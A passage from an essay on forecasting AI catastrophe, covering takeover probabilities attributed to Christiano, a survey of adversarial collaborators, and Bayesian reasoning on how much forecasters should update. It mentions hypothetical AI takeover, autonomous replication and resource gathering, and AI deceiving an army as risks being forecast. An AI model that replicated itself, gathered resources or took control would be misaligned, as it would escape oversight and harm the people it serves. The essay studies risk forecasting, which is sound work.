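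Christiano's recent statements forecast capability and harm separately. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview by Patel (2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. He gives a 10% chance of a takeover in the next year. Together, these figures suggest about a 30% chance of a takeover if such a system arrives, although they may rest on different assumptions. Someone could accept his timeline and reject the 30%, or the reverse, and each disagreement would need a different crux.

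### Scientists who ran a test together

Adversarial collaborators in other fields have gone further than the AI forecasters by agreeing on a test, running it and seeing the results. About a third of those surveyed reported that at least one side changed its beliefs, but the details in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* are less encouraging.

The survey went to 87 people, and the 29 who replied came from 13 projects that had led to a publication or were close to one. None of them said that the results had supported the opponent's view more than their own. Those who reported a change said either that both sides had moved about equally or that the opponent had moved toward them. Five complained that their opponent had not moved far enough. If some of these projects had a losing side, the scholars on it either didn't reply or didn't think they had lost, and the researchers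 consider both explanations.

The scholars may also have had good reasons to keep their views. Some experiments were inconclusive, and others showed that each theory held under different conditions. A moderator of several projects had never seen anyone completely change their mind, but thought "the results so far have not warranted that". One team, however, found that its own choice of analysis had caused part of the conflict, and said it had definitely changed its view.

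These scholars had designed their tests together, in fields where an experiment takes months. People who disagree about AI have to interpret events that nobody designed as tests, so it will be easier for them to interpret the results in their own favor. One collaborator advised keeping careful notes of "predictions, beliefs, conditional beliefs". The AI studies have done this, which gives them an advantage over most of the projects in the survey, where the only record of a change in belief was the scholars' memory.

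### How an answer can leave people unmoved

People can dispute whether the event happened. The rules for the METR question are unusually detailed, but they still let the testers decide what counts as "effective" replication or resource gathering. If two testing groups disagree, a panel will try to determine what most such groups believe. Agreeing on the judges beforehand prevents an argument about the result, but someone could accept the panel's ruling and still consider the result unimportant because they think the testers set the bar too low.

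People can also reinterpret an event after it happens. Williams asks whether the Riemann proof is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". A skeptic might reply that a computer can check every step of a proof, so success in mathematics says little about AI that has to run a company or deceive an army. That may well be right, but we can check whether it is an excuse by asking what the skeptic would have concluded if AI had kept failing at famous problems. By the weighted-average rule, a yes can leave an estimate unchanged only if a no would have left it unchanged too. So if the skeptic would have worried less after those failures, they must worry at least a little more after the proof.

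People have a better reason for barely changing their beliefs after an answer that everyone expected, such as a yes to the question about bug-free code. Their estimates already account for most of it. Expectations also change during the wait. By November, someone who had followed the Olympiad result in 2025 and the Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026 may already have thought a proof of the Riemann hypothesis quite likely. Researchers would find almost no change between that person's estimates from the weeks before and after the proof, so they should compare the latest estimate with the one from 2023.

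The most frustrating case is when a new crux replaces the old one. The skeptic discussed earlier thinks that five things must all go wrong, each with a 30% chance, which makes the risk 0.24%. If one of the five happens, the estimate should rise to 0.81%. But the skeptic might then think of another thing that must go wrong, also with a 30% chance, which would return the estimate to 0.24%. Someone who can always add another condition will never become more worried.

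The concerned side can do the same in reverse. A person who thinks five things must go right could respond to each success by adding another requirement. Sometimes the new obstacle or requirement is real, and the person noticed it only because the old one stopped mattering. Organizers can at least check whether it was on the person's original list. If it wasn't, they can ask why it should count now, and whether the person has looked equally hard for considerations that point the other way.

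### When a small change is reasonable

Most participants in the 2023 study predicted small changes. A skeptic who goes from 0.10% to 0.12% after the mathematics result is responding correctly if they think such a result is 1.2 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. A critic can disagree about what the proof means and argue that the ratio should be ten, but the small change is not evidence that the skeptic ignored the proof.

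The same allowance applies to the concerned group. If the METR question resolves no, the median concerned participant should drop from 25% to about 23%. Skeptics who expect the group to admit defeat will be disappointed, but a drop of this size is what the concerned participants said they would make.

Small changes should still add up. If ten independent events each justified multiplying an estimate by 1.2, a skeptic who started at 0.1% should end at about 0.6%. Real events overlap, as the four AI results in the tournament did, so the total change should be smaller. But a skeptic who has seen ten such events and still says 0.1% needs to point to offsetting evidence from the same period. So does a concerned participant whose estimate hasn't fallen after years without the predicted warning signs.
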